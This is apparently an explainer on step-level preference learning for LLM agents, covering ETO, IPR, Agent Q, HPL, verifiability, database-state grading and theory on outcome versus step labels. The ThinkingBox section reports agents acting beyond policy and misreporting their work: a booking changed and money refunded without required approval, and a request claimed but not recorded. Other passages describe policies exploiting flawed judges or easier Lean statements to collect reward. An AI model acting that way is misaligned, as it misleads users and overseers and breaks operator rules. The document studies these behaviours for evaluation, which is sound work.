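The expert trajectories were important. Without them, ETO lowered the untrained model's WebShop score from 17.9 to 12.5. Fine-tuning the untrained model on its own better attempts instead raised the score to 48.4, and adding ETO after that raised it to 51.2. Preference learning seems to work better once an agent performs reasonably well.

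Song and colleagues acknowledge that ETO treats a failed attempt as wrong from its first action. They also tried a step-level version, in which the agent follows the expert for the first $t-1$ steps, chooses its own action at step $t$ and continues to the end. If its final score is lower than the expert's, its action at step $t$ becomes the dispreferred one.

With the learning rate and $\beta$ unchanged, this version scored 8.3 on WebShop. A learning rate ten times lower and a $\beta$ five times higher raised the score to 62.8, still slightly below that of the model it started from. Song and colleagues suggest that the estimates of action quality were inaccurate. Each estimate came from a single continuation, so a sound choice at step three counts as a mistake if the agent picks the wrong size at step six. An agent that finishes correctly after half of its sound choices would have about half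 of them labelled as mistakes.

### IPR: scoring each action with rollouts

Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, use several continuations per action instead of one. Their method, IPR, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a model on successful trajectories from GPT-4.
2. Take one of these trajectories and give the agent its first $t-1$ steps as history.
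3. Let the agent choose its own action at step $t$ and continue to the end.
4. Run five rollouts from just after the expert's action and five from just after the agent's, and average the outcome scores for each. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model produces the rollouts.
5. Keep the pair if the expert's action scores higher by more than a threshold and the agent's own attempt also ended with a lower score than the expert's.
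6. Repeat for every step of every expert trajectory, train on the pairs, and begin again with the improved agent.

Suppose the expert chooses "black and blue" at step seven of the shoe-buying task and the agent chooses "plain black". Of five rollouts after the expert's choice, four score 1 and one scores 0.75, for an average of 0.95. After the agent's choice, the agent corrects the colour in one rollout, which scores 1, and the other four score 0.75, for an average of 0.80. The difference of 0.15 is far above the WebShop threshold of 0.01, so the method keeps the pair if the agent's own attempt also scored lower than the expert's.

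The threshold is much stricter in ALFWorld, at 0.5. Each rollout there scores 0 or 1, so with five rollouts per action, the expert's action must succeed at least three more times than the other action. If both actions have a true success rate of 50%, this happens by chance about 5% of the time.

The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{outcome}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{branch}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitate}}$$

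$\mathcal{L}_{\text{outcome}}$ compares whole attempts, as in ETO. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{branch}}$ uses the step-level pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{branch}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(\tau^w_{\geq t} \mid x, h_t) - g_\theta(\tau^l_{\geq t} \mid x, h_t)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Here $\tau^w_{\geq t}$ and $\tau^l_{\geq t}$ are the expert's and the agent's attempts from step $t$ to the end. The rollouts score a single action, but the loss also covers everything after it, so a bad action at step seven still penalizes sound actions at steps eight and nine.

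The imitation loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitate}}$ raises the probability of the expert's trajectory directly. DPO only widens the gap between the preferred and rejected options, and it can do this while both become less likely. This is especially risky for agents because usually only a few of the many possible actions are right.

Xiong, Song and colleagues tested IPR on Llama-2-7B. Step-PPO, in the table below, is a reinforcement-learning method that uses step-level rewards too:

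| Method | WebShop | InterCodeSQL | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.2 | 54.9 | 60.0 | 67.2 | 60.6 |
| Step-PPO | 64.0 | 60.2 | 65.7 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 57.2 | 68.6 | 72.4 | 66.4 |
| IPR | 71.3 | 61.3 | 70.3 | 74.7 | 69.4 |

IPR came first in every column, but some of its leads are small. The two ALFWorld test sets have 140 and 134 tasks, so its lead over ETO is two or three tasks on each. The scores for ETO and IPR are the best from any round of training. The ETO scores on WebShop and ALFWorld match those that Song and colleagues had published, but Song and colleagues' fine-tuned model started from 63.1 on WebShop instead of 60.2.

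Removing parts of the loss gives more direct evidence about the step-level pairs. Without the step-level term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{branch}}$, scores fell by 4.9 points on WebShop, 3.3 on InterCodeSQL and 4.5 on the unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks. Removing the comparison of whole attempts lowered scores by only 1.1 to 2.3 points. The agent depended most on imitating good examples, and without imitation its scores fell by almost 10 points on WebShop and ALFWorld and almost 30 on InterCodeSQL.

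More rounds of training didn't always help. The WebShop score was 63.6 after the first round and 71.3 after the fourth, then fell to 68.1 after the fifth. InterCodeSQL also peaked in the fourth round, and ALFWorld in the third. Xiong, Song and colleagues suspect that the agent overfit because it explored the same training tasks too much. Deciding when to stop is easy in these environments because a program can score the agent after every round. Without such a score, a trainer could easily continue past the peak.

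### How accurate are the step scores?

IPR infers step labels from outcomes, so Xiong, Song and colleagues measured how often it ranks two actions correctly. They used WebShop, with the shop's scoring rule extended to score every page. A results page gets the score of the best product on it, and a product page gets the best score available under any choice of options. Each action gets the score of the page it leads to.

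The rollouts agreed with this ranking for up to 82% of the pairs. Accuracy was highest when Llama-2-13B produced the rollouts. It also rose with the number of rollouts, but using more than five made little difference.

However, the test only included pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.35, while the WebShop training data included differences as small as 0.01, so the training labels were probably less accurate than those tested. The page scores are approximate too, but they provide a check that most environments lack, because the shop's program has a record of what the request was for.

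The rollouts also lengthen training, which took 5.3 hours with IPR, 2.5 with ETO and one with supervised fine-tuning alone. To avoid running new rollouts for every model, the researchers trained a reward model on 70,000 actions they had already scored. With the reward model instead of rollouts, Llama-2-7B scored 68.9 on WebShop, compared with 67.4 for ETO and 71.3 for IPR with rollouts. Llama-3-8B, whose actions were not in the reward model's training data, scored 70.6, compared with 66.2 for ETO and 72.0 for IPR with rollouts. A reward model can thus replace many of the later rollouts, but its training data still came from rollouts that a program had scored.

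### Training the scorer instead of the agent

Zhai and colleagues use step-level pairs without changing the agent. They run a tree search and pair the action on the best path with the lowest-valued alternative at the same point. They then train a separate model with 1.3 billion parameters on these pairs. On a new task, the agent proposes five actions at each step and carries out the one this model scores highest. The score is a Q-value, the expected result of taking an action and then continuing.

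This approach works with models that outsiders can't fine-tune. It requires going back to an earlier state only while collecting the training data, because when the agent is in use, the choice comes before the action.

The scorer raised the average WebShop score of Phi-3-mini, the small model that generated its training data, from 0.30 to 0.61. ETO reached 0.53 with the same model. The scorer also raised GPT-4-turbo's score from 0.58 to 0.64, although none of its training data came from that model. On HotPotQA, Phi-3-mini improved from 0.20 to 0.35 and GPT-4-turbo from 0.44 to 0.50. Each test set had only 100 tasks, so the smaller gains are uncertain.

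To test the value of step-level pairs, Zhai and colleagues trained a second scorer on whole attempts. With five candidate actions per step, Phi-3-mini scored 0.61 on WebShop with the step-level scorer and 0.50 with the whole-attempt scorer. The comparison is cleaner than most because the agent and the way of choosing actions stayed the same.

The step-level scorer ranked 83% of new pairs correctly on WebShop but only 67% on HotPotQA. Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference partly to HotPotQA's all-or-nothing score, which gives the search less information for ranking actions. They also stop each search at the first full score, which leaves fewer attempts for estimating values.

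OREO (2024), a reinforcement-learning method for fixed data sets, trains a value function and the policy together. It can learn from individual attempts with outcome labels, so it doesn't need preference pairs. Its reported results on mathematics and ALFWorld were better than those of earlier methods of this kind.

### Agent Q: from a simulated shop to a live website

Putta and colleagues apply tree search and step-level DPO to web pages. At each page, the agent proposes several actions, and a copy of the same base model ranks them by how useful they seem for the task. The value of an action combines two estimates:

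$$Q(h,a) = \alpha\,\tilde{Q}(h,a) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{Q}(h,a)$$

The value $\tilde{Q}$ is the average outcome of the attempts that passed through the action, and $\hat{Q}$ comes from the model's ranking. Two actions on the same page form a pair if their values differ by more than a threshold.

On WebShop, this training beat DPO applied to whole attempts by only 0.9 points. The test had 1,087 tasks and success rates were around 40%, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Putta and colleagues attribute the small gain to the shortness of the tasks, which average 6.8 steps. They argue that an agent can work out which actions mattered in such short tasks from outcomes alone.

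Booking a table on OpenTable takes 13.9 steps on average, and step-level training made a larger difference. The starting model, Llama-3-70B, booked successfully in 18.6% of attempts. Fine-tuning it on 600 successful attempts raised this to 67.2%, and the other methods started from there:

| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| DPO on whole attempts | 71.8% |
| Step-level DPO, values from outcomes only | 75.2% |
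| Step-level DPO, values from outcomes and the model's ranking | 81.7% |

Branching at individual steps added 3.4 points over whole-attempt DPO, and having a language model rank the possible actions added another 6.5. The ranking therefore accounted for most of the gain, though outcome scores still helped set the actions' values.

The trained agent's success rate rose to 95.4% when it could also search at test time. However, this kind of search tries several actions and backtracks, which is risky on sites where actions have lasting effects.

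The outcome scores also came from a language model. Putta and colleagues found it difficult to use a program to measure success on a live site, so they gave GPT-4-V a screenshot of the final page and a summary of the agent's actions. It checked the date and time, the party size, the customer's details, and whether the agent had clicked to complete the reservation. They had first tried a text-only model, but human checks showed that a model with vision classified the outcomes more accurately. GPT-4-V seems to have scored the final tests too, so an agent that had learned to exploit its errors would have looked better than it was.

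Even so, checking a booking is easier than grading an essay, because it has a definite right answer. OpenTable's own database would show whether a booking is for four people at seven o'clock. The researchers used GPT-4-V in place of a checking program that they couldn't readily write.

### Grouping actions

*Solving the Granularity Mismatch* proposes Hierarchical Preference Learning (HPL), which adds comparisons between short groups of actions as a compromise between noisy step-level labels and coarse comparisons of whole attempts. For example, taking an apple from a fridge involves walking to the fridge, opening it and picking up the apple. Each action achieves little by itself, but together they complete a recognisable part of the task.

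HPL divides each expert trajectory into groups of steps. In the most successful version, GPT-4o splits the trajectory by apparent purpose. The agent then produces an alternative group of the same length from the same history, and five rollouts from the end of each group estimate its value. Training starts with short groups that differ clearly in value and later adds longer groups and closer comparisons. The loss combines imitation of the expert with comparisons of groups, whole attempts and continuations from a single step.

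For a given success rate, five rollouts have the same sampling error whether they follow one action or three. Grouping actions can still make the labels more accurate, because groups that differ in several actions can have a larger gap in success rate, which is easier to detect. For example, with success rates of 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, the share of untied pairs ranked in the wrong order falls from about 21% to below 1%.

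HPL also includes a theorem that groups of a suitable length reduce the variance of the loss while adding little bias. The theorem assumes that rewards are discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, but these environments give a reward only at the end, and a $\gamma$ close to 1 describes them best. For $\gamma = 0.99$, $\beta = 0.1$, a maximum reward of 1 and an allowed bias of 0.1, the theorem's formula gives groups of more than 500 actions. The theorem only covers groups shorter than the whole attempt, so it offers little guidance for tasks of ten or twenty steps.

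The experiments are more informative. They include new runs of ETO and IPR from the same fine-tuned models, repeated with three random seeds. The scores below average six results from ALFWorld, WebShop and InterCodeSQL:

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52.0 | 60.9 |
| ETO | 55.4 | 63.5 |
| IPR | 55.5 | 63.8 |
| HPL, groups chosen by GPT-4o | 59.4 | 67.3 |

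In the HPL experiments, IPR's three-point advantage over ETO almost disappears. One reason may be that the agent explores the environment only once, whereas IPR originally needed several rounds of training to overtake ETO. After its first round on WebShop, IPR scored 63.6, below ETO's 67.4. The base models and expert trajectories also differed. The benefit of step-level pairs over pairs of whole attempts seems to depend heavily on the training setup.

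HPL did better than both, and removing the group comparisons lowered its scores more than removing either of the other two kinds of comparison. Most of its advantage came from ALFWorld, where, with the 7B model, it beat IPR by 9.5 points on familiar tasks and 6.0 on unfamiliar ones, compared with about 1.5 points in each of the other two environments. ALFWorld's chores may suit this method particularly well because they divide naturally into parts such as finding an object, cleaning it and putting it away.

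## Why were mathematics and code the main testbeds, and how far is that still true?

Li, Gao and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that earlier step-wise methods "mainly focus on code generation and math reasoning tasks" because correct trajectories are easy to obtain there. Their paper, *Iterative Tool Usage Exploration for Multimodal Agents via Step-wise Preference Tuning*, introduced a method for agents that work with images, documents and web searches, where correct trajectories are hard to obtain.

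They cite five earlier methods. Step-DPO, Step-Controlled DPO and the step-level value method of Chen and colleagues are for mathematics. OREO covers both mathematics and the simulated household chores of ALFWorld. SDPO trains agents for social conversations, which a language model scores. None of the five is mainly for generating code.

The claim is therefore about right for mathematics, but it leaves out much of the work on agents. WebShop and ScienceWorld involve neither mathematics nor programming, but researchers used them, like competition problems, because a program can check the outcome of each attempt. Apart from SDPO, the choice of testbeds for the methods on the list has depended more on automatic outcome checks than on subject. Mathematics and code had such checks early, along with several other advantages.

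### What mathematics and code offer

The most obvious advantage of mathematics and code is that checking an answer takes little compute, which makes it practical to run thousands of rollouts per problem. But faulty reasoning can still reach the right answer and pass the check.

Database queries have a similar problem. InterCodeSQL and similar benchmarks grade a query by the records it returns, but Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Putting Task Expertise into RL* that queries with different meanings can return the same records. Suppose a query should find the customers who ordered something in 2025, but the model leaves out the year. If the test database only contains orders from 2025, the query passes. Zhu and colleagues changed the reward and had experts verify the training set. Their model then beat the human score of about 93% on BIRD, a benchmark of database questions.

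For ordinary code, the quality of the check depends on the tests. If a program gives the wrong result on 5% of inputs, it will pass ten randomly chosen tests about 60% of the time, and fifty tests about 8% of the time. This also affects step-level labels. Let $q$ be the true success rate after a step, and $f$ the share of faulty programs that pass the tests. The success rate that the trainer observes is

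$$q' = q + (1-q)f,$$

so the observed difference between two steps is

$$q'_1 - q'_2 = (1-f)(q_1 - q_2).$$

With $f = 0.6$, two steps with true success rates of 0.6 and 0.2 appear to have rates of 0.84 and 0.68. The gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.16, so the trainer needs between five and six times as many rollouts to detect it equally reliably. Even with more rollouts, some of the programs marked as successes won't work.

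In mathematics, two competent readers will also nearly always agree on whether a line follows from the lines before it. Such agreement about errors is much less common in code. For example, if one function returns a temperature in Celsius and another expects Fahrenheit, the tests fail, and changing either function would fix the program. Which function is wrong depends on a convention that the tests may not record.

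Steps are also hard to define in code. A line in a mathematical solution usually makes a claim that is true or false, but a line of code that sets a total to zero makes no claim, and whether it is a good line depends on code the model hasn't written yet. A trainer could treat a line, a function or an entire edit as the step. Wu and colleagues avoided the choice by penalizing whichever lines had changed between a failing program and a passing one. Steps are easier to define for coding agents because each turn ends with an action, but one action may rewrite several files.

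Resampling from an earlier step carries no risk in mathematics. It is nearly as convenient in code if the agent works in a container, a sealed copy of a computer's files and software that the trainer can duplicate. It is less convenient when the program sends messages or changes records outside the container.

Mathematics and code also have large stocks of problems that people have already solved. Programming sites publish exercises with tests attached. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found no ready-made collection of tasks with answers for their agents, so they had a language model invent the tasks and generate many of the accompanying files. Open research problems have no stored answers. Even a large stock becomes less useful as models improve, because a problem that the model always solves can't help to rank its steps. A problem that it never solves can't help either.

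The last advantage of checkable answers is that researchers can use them to test the trained model. Lai and colleagues used GPT-4 to find errors, but the MATH benchmark scored the trained model against stored answers, so a model that had only learned to produce steps that GPT-4 would approve would not have scored higher. Even Li and colleagues, who trained their agent on an AI judge's preferences, tested it on benchmarks that count correct answers. This protects against a bad judge, but if training rewards correct answers reached by bad arguments, a benchmark that checks only answers will reward them too.

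### Checking and repeating

The AI researcher Jason Wei turned this pattern into a general claim in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid. Other tasks are the reverse: checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it, and it would take years to find out whether a diet of bison and broccoli is good for people in general. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He names five properties that help:

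- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions by quality.

Most benchmarks lack the last property, a continuous score, because they mark a solution as either right or wrong. Wei notes that averaging many such marks produces a continuous score. The Monte Carlo estimate does this averaging for a single step.

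Wei supports the law by observing that AI systems had solved most of the benchmarks people had proposed, and that most of those were easy to verify. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, which weakens the evidence considerably. If nearly all well-known benchmarks are easy to verify, nearly all solved benchmarks will be too, whether or not easy verification made them solvable. A fair test would compare tasks of similar difficulty that differ in how easy they are to check, and he doesn't offer one.

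His other argument, about mechanism, is stronger. A fast, accurate check lets a trainer make many informative updates. The methods for building step-level pairs work this way, and they get predictably worse when the check is slow or noisy.

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that a good check isn't enough for fast progress. AI had improved more slowly at using ordinary websites and applications than at coding, although success is easy to verify in both. For example, a trainer can check whether an agent ordered the right item. Patel attributes the difference to computer use lacking "grindability": a trainer can't easily run many attempts in parallel from the same starting point, in a simulator that responds in the same way each time. A thousand coding agents can each work on an identical copy of a software project,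 but Amazon will detect and block a thousand agents practising the same checkout on its site.

Developers can build copies of popular websites for agents to practise on, but Patel describes this as slow, labour-intensive work, at least until AI can do it. Tasks like winning a lawsuit or building a business are harder cases. Their outcomes are fairly clear but may take years to arrive, and nobody can rerun those years with one decision changed.

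Patel acknowledges that progress on computer use may also be slow because models get less high-quality visual data in pretraining and because video quickly fills their context windows. The comparison with coding therefore can't isolate the effect of grindability.

Step-wise preference learning needs repeated attempts from the same history to build its step-level pairs, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning can use the outcome of a single attempt, even if it learns slowly. With five rollouts per action, comparing two opening moves in a lawsuit would take ten lawsuits, all starting with the same facts and the same court.

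Being easy to check and being easy to repeat are separate properties, and a task can have either one without the other:

| Task | Can a program check the result? | Can a trainer restart from any step? |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Yes, with a stored answer | Yes |
| Code in a container | Yes, as well as the tests allow | Yes, by copying the container |
| Shopping in WebShop | Yes | Yes, by replaying the clicks |
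| Booking on a live website | Only with access to the site's records | Usually not |
| A lawsuit | Yes, after months or years | No |
| An essay | No | Yes |

A trainer can generate alternative next paragraphs for an essay as easily as alternative lines of algebra, but lacks a way to tell which is better. Since a language model's judgment is easy to get, writing is a more natural place to try AI judges than a lawsuit, where the trainer can't generate the alternatives either.

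### Making more tasks checkable

Whether a task is verifiable depends partly on how much preparation people are willing to do. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a set of tests for a programming exercise. Somebody has to write these first, but they can then be used to grade any number of attempts.

Proof checkers are much stricter than comparison with a stored answer. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. Its library, Mathlib, contains a large body of mathematics that Lean has already checked. Lean accepts a proof only if every inference follows. Comparing a final number with a stored answer doesn't check the inferences, and many theorems have no such number.

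Lean still leaves a person with something to check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), an explanation of how to interpret such proofs, stresses the difference between a statement and its proof. One example looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \geq 3$,

$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n.$$

In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, so setting $a$, $b$ and $c$ to zero makes the two sides equal and the statement false. Lean accepts the statement as properly written but would reject any attempt to prove it. A formal statement that is accidentally easier than the intended one is more dangerous for training, because the model can prove it and collect the reward without solving the intended problem.

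In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, a little under half of them with Lean code. Of 290 theorems that came with code, Xena counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries, so the code doesn't establish the conjecture. OpenAI had never said the code always covered the main result, but a trainer who rewarded a model whenever its code compiled would be assuming that it did.

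Reading the statement can be a lot of work. When a problem uses concepts that Mathlib doesn't contain, somebody has to define them first. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. In the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions that matter for the statement take up around 5,600 lines. Running the check can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines, and the mathematician behind Xena had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to compile it.

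These are extreme cases, and most training problems are far smaller. For those, Lean comes closer than anything else to providing ground truth for individual steps. Lean rejects any line that doesn't follow, so GPT-4 isn't needed to locate the error. But an accepted line can still be useless. Rewriting $a + b$ as $b + a$ and then changing it back is valid, but it brings the proof no closer. To choose between two valid steps, a trainer still needs rollouts or a prediction of which step is more likely to lead to a proof.

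### Checking what an agent leaves behind

Even in office work, many tasks end with a change to a database, such as a new date for a booking or a refund for a customer. Microsoft's ThinkingBox grades agents by checking the records they leave behind and disregards their own accounts of what they did, as Kundu (2026) explains in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*.

The difference matters because an agent's account of what it did can be wrong. In one case, an agent told a traveller that it had added a request for a quiet room, but the booking's special requests field was still empty. A judge that read only the conversation would probably have marked the task as complete.

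*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), the paper on ThinkingBox, describes 507 tasks from areas such as retail, hotels, car insurance and IT support. In each, the agent works in its own copy of the company's systems, talks to a simulated customer and must follow company policy. A program written for that task then checks the final state of the database. The agent can take any route to the correct state, but it fails if any change is missing, wrong or extra. Some tasks also check particular features of the agent's final reply.

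Extra changes are easy to overlook. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a traveller who wants to switch a 1,450-dollar hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room. Company policy requires a manager's approval first. In 15 of 20 attempts, Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, changed the room without approval, refunded money and told the traveller that everything was done. The traveller would have been pleased, and a check that looked only for the new room type would have passed these attempts.

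Microsoft then used the same check as a reward for reinforcement learning on tasks outside the benchmark. After 50 training steps, the model left the booking and payments unchanged in all 20 attempts. The number of benchmark tasks it passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107.

PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a summary of the training release, reports that the average success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. This is a much smaller change than in the number of tasks passed every time, which nearly tripled. The number of tasks that the model passed at least once fell slightly, from 453 to 446. Training seems to have made the model more consistent at tasks it could already sometimes do, without extending the range of tasks it could do.

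The choice of training tasks fits this explanation. The researchers ran the original model several times on each candidate task and kept 187 on which it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. The training method, GRPO, learns from differences between attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing when every attempt gets the same score. It is also uncertain how far the improvement carries over to other kinds of work. PyTorchKR points out that Microsoft's blog post describes the benchmark's domains as different from those of the training tasks, while the documentation released with the code describes them as the same.

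This training used only outcomes, with no step-level pairs. However, a program scores the result and every attempt gets its own copy of the environment, which are the two things such pairs would require. Replaying an attempt might be less exact than in WebShop, because a simulated customer may word its answer to the same question differently each time.

Database checks work only when the correct final state is known in advance or someone can write rules for it, and more engineering won't remove that limit. A program can confirm that an agent issued the refund the policy requires, but it can't determine from the database whether the policy was sensible or whether the agent's explanation would make sense to an upset customer.

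### How far the claim holds in late 2026

Developers have spent heavily on building environments of this kind. In September 2025, the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than a billion dollars on them over the following year. In an article for the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain describe reinforcement-learning environments as central to how the leading companies train their models.

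Code still seems to have the largest share of research on training agents. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026), which presents a model for professional work, describes recent research as concentrated on verifiable tasks, with coding consistently the largest part. It contrasts these tasks with writing documents such as a memo on a possible acquisition or a chronology for a lawsuit, which unit tests can't grade. Paper Instruments sells an alternative, so it has an interest in describing the field this way, but its account of where the research has gone matches the published work on step-level pairs.

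Li and colleagues' 2025 statement was already too narrow if taken literally, and it has become more so as companies build checks for office tasks. It still fairly describes most of the work if "code and mathematics" is shorthand for tasks that a program can grade.

Some evidence suggests that this concentration affects what AI can do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They agree that progress has been rapid on tasks with easily checked results, which most measurements of progress towards AI that automates AI research use. For comparison, they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research and sent the resulting papers to expert reviewers, who clearly rejected them.

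Wei had predicted something similar, with AI becoming much better at the tasks that are easiest to verify. But the rejected papers show a gap at only one point in time, so they can't show whether it is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models. Progress on open-ended work is also harder to see because experts must spend time reading the results for each measurement, whereas researchers can score a new model on a benchmark with stored answers within hours of its release. Some of the apparent difference may arise because people measure performance on verifiable tasks much more often.

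## If outcomes can be checked, are step labels needed?

On a verifiable task, a program can label finished attempts with almost no human work or compute. Labels for individual steps require human readers, another model or many extra rollouts, so they are worth having only if the agent learns something from them that it wouldn't learn from outcomes, or learns it faster.

### The case for step labels

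The best-known evidence for step labels comes from Lightman and colleagues, who trained reward models to choose between solutions written by a fixed model. In their test, known as best-of-N selection, the fixed model writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model picks one, and a program checks that solution's answer.

The process reward model (PRM) trained on human step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems when choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem. It beat an outcome reward model and a majority vote over the answers at every number of solutions, and its lead grew as that number increased. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

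However, the two reward models had learned from different solutions. The PRM's human labellers mostly read wrong solutions that an earlier version of the model had rated highly, because these exposed its mistakes. The outcome model learned from 100 random solutions per problem, a set about ten times larger.

To compare the labels fairly, Lightman and colleagues used their trained PRM to label solutions for smaller reward models. They trained each small model on the same solutions with one of three kinds of label: a PRM label for every step, a PRM label for the whole solution, or a check of the final answer. The step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. The PRM's whole-solution labels also did noticeably better than the answer check, which accepts solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

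Checking the final answer is the purest form of outcome supervision, but Lightman and colleagues suspect that MATH exaggerates its main weakness, which is that it accepts solutions that reach the right answer by luck. They consider the whole-solution verdicts a more relevant baseline, though they invite readers to draw their own conclusions. Step labels have a smaller but still clear advantage over that baseline. However, the verdicts came from a model trained on 800,000 step labels, so neither baseline shows what a very accurate outcome check could do without help from step labels.

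An earlier paper, *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), found that step-level and outcome-level supervision led to similar final performance on grade-school mathematics, though step-level feedback reduced the number of right answers reached by wrong reasoning. Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, far more human feedback and harder problems, any of which could explain why they found a larger difference.

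### Training on outcomes alone

Lightman and colleagues used their reward models only to rank solutions, not to train the model that generated them. Ranking is a less demanding test of a reward model than training, because a policy in training has repeated chances to find steps that the reward model scores too highly.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained mainly by rewarding correct final answers. The developers tried process reward models and dropped them. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to tell whether an intermediate step was correct, because automatic labels weren't reliable enough and human labels wouldn't scale. They also expected the policy to exploit any learned reward model, which would then need retraining, and that takes extra resources. They still thought process reward models were useful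 for ranking finished answers, so this doesn't contradict the best-of-N results.

DeepSeek-R1's success shows that outcome rewards can be enough to train a strong reasoner. Good step labels might still have helped, since nobody trained the same model with and without them. Xiong, Payani and Fekri came closer to a controlled test and found that Step-DPO scored about the same as GRPO, which uses only outcomes.

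### How much outcomes reveal about steps

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. Their argument starts with a fixed collection of attempts, each labelled only with its total score $R$, and assumes that this total is the sum of a hidden reward for each step. The learner looks for the step-reward function whose sums best match the totals:

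$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{(\tau, R)} \Big( \sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t, a_t) - R \Big)^2$$

Here $s_t$ is the state (the situation) in which the agent takes step $a_t$, the horizon $H$ is the number of steps, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate functions. Suppose attempts in which the agent reads the product description score 0.2 higher than otherwise similar attempts in which it doesn't. The fitted function will assign about 0.2 to reading the description, although nobody labelled that step. The learner uses this function to fill in the missing step rewards, then passes the data to any algorithm that needs them.

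Let $J(\pi)$ be the average total score of a policy $\pi$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the estimate based on the fitted rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts and $C$ measures *coverage*. To find $C$, take every action in every state, divide how often $\pi$ would take it by how often it appears in the data, and keep the largest ratio. If a good policy reads the description in 80% of attempts and the data include this in only 10%, that ratio is 8. If the data never include it, the ratio is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing.

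The theorem requires coverage of single actions, which is much easier to get than coverage of whole attempts. Suppose the data come from an agent that chooses at random between two options at each of ten steps. Each option appears half the time, so no single action has a ratio above 2, but any particular sequence of ten choices appears on average only once in 1,024 attempts.

For language models, this advantage depends on what counts as a state. If the state is everything in the model's context, the state at step ten includes the nine earlier choices, so covering the last action is as hard as covering the whole attempt. The theorem helps most when different histories lead to the same situation, for example, when several routes through an online shop end at the same product page.

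Polynomial factors can also be large. To keep the error bound constant, $n$ has to grow with the cube of $H$, so going from 10 steps to 100 requires a thousand times as many attempts. This is an upper limit, so the learner may need fewer. Ren and Xie (2026) show in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that learning from outcomes alone takes about $H$ times as many attempts as learning from step rewards, if the step rewards add up to the outcome. Their hardest case has only two actions per step and a fully predictable environment, so the extra attempts are needed entirely because many rewards are combined into one number. A software agent that takes 64 turns could therefore need on the order of 64 times as many attempts. That may be practical for short calculations, but not for agent runs that each take an hour.

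The assumption that rewards add up matters even more. It roughly fits WebShop, where a purchase earns part of its score for each requirement it meets, but it fits badly when a single mistake ruins the result. Ren and Xie model such tasks by multiplying step scores of 0 or 1, so that an attempt succeeds only if every step does. They prove that getting within one eighth of the best possible success rate on a task with $H$ steps can require at least $2^{H-2}$ attempts, which is 256 for ten steps and about 270 million for thirty.

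Step labels can help even when outcomes can be checked, as a combination lock shows. If the lock opens only when every dial is right, a failed attempt gives almost no information about any one dial. If a learner were also told which dials were right, it could find the combination in a handful of attempts.

But the lock is hard because random attempts almost never open it. If a policy already succeeds one time in five, its successes provide complete examples to learn from, and training on outcome labels can improve it considerably. The need for exponentially many attempts arises on long tasks that the policy almost never completes, where a trainer needs step labels, partial credit or expert demonstrations to get started.

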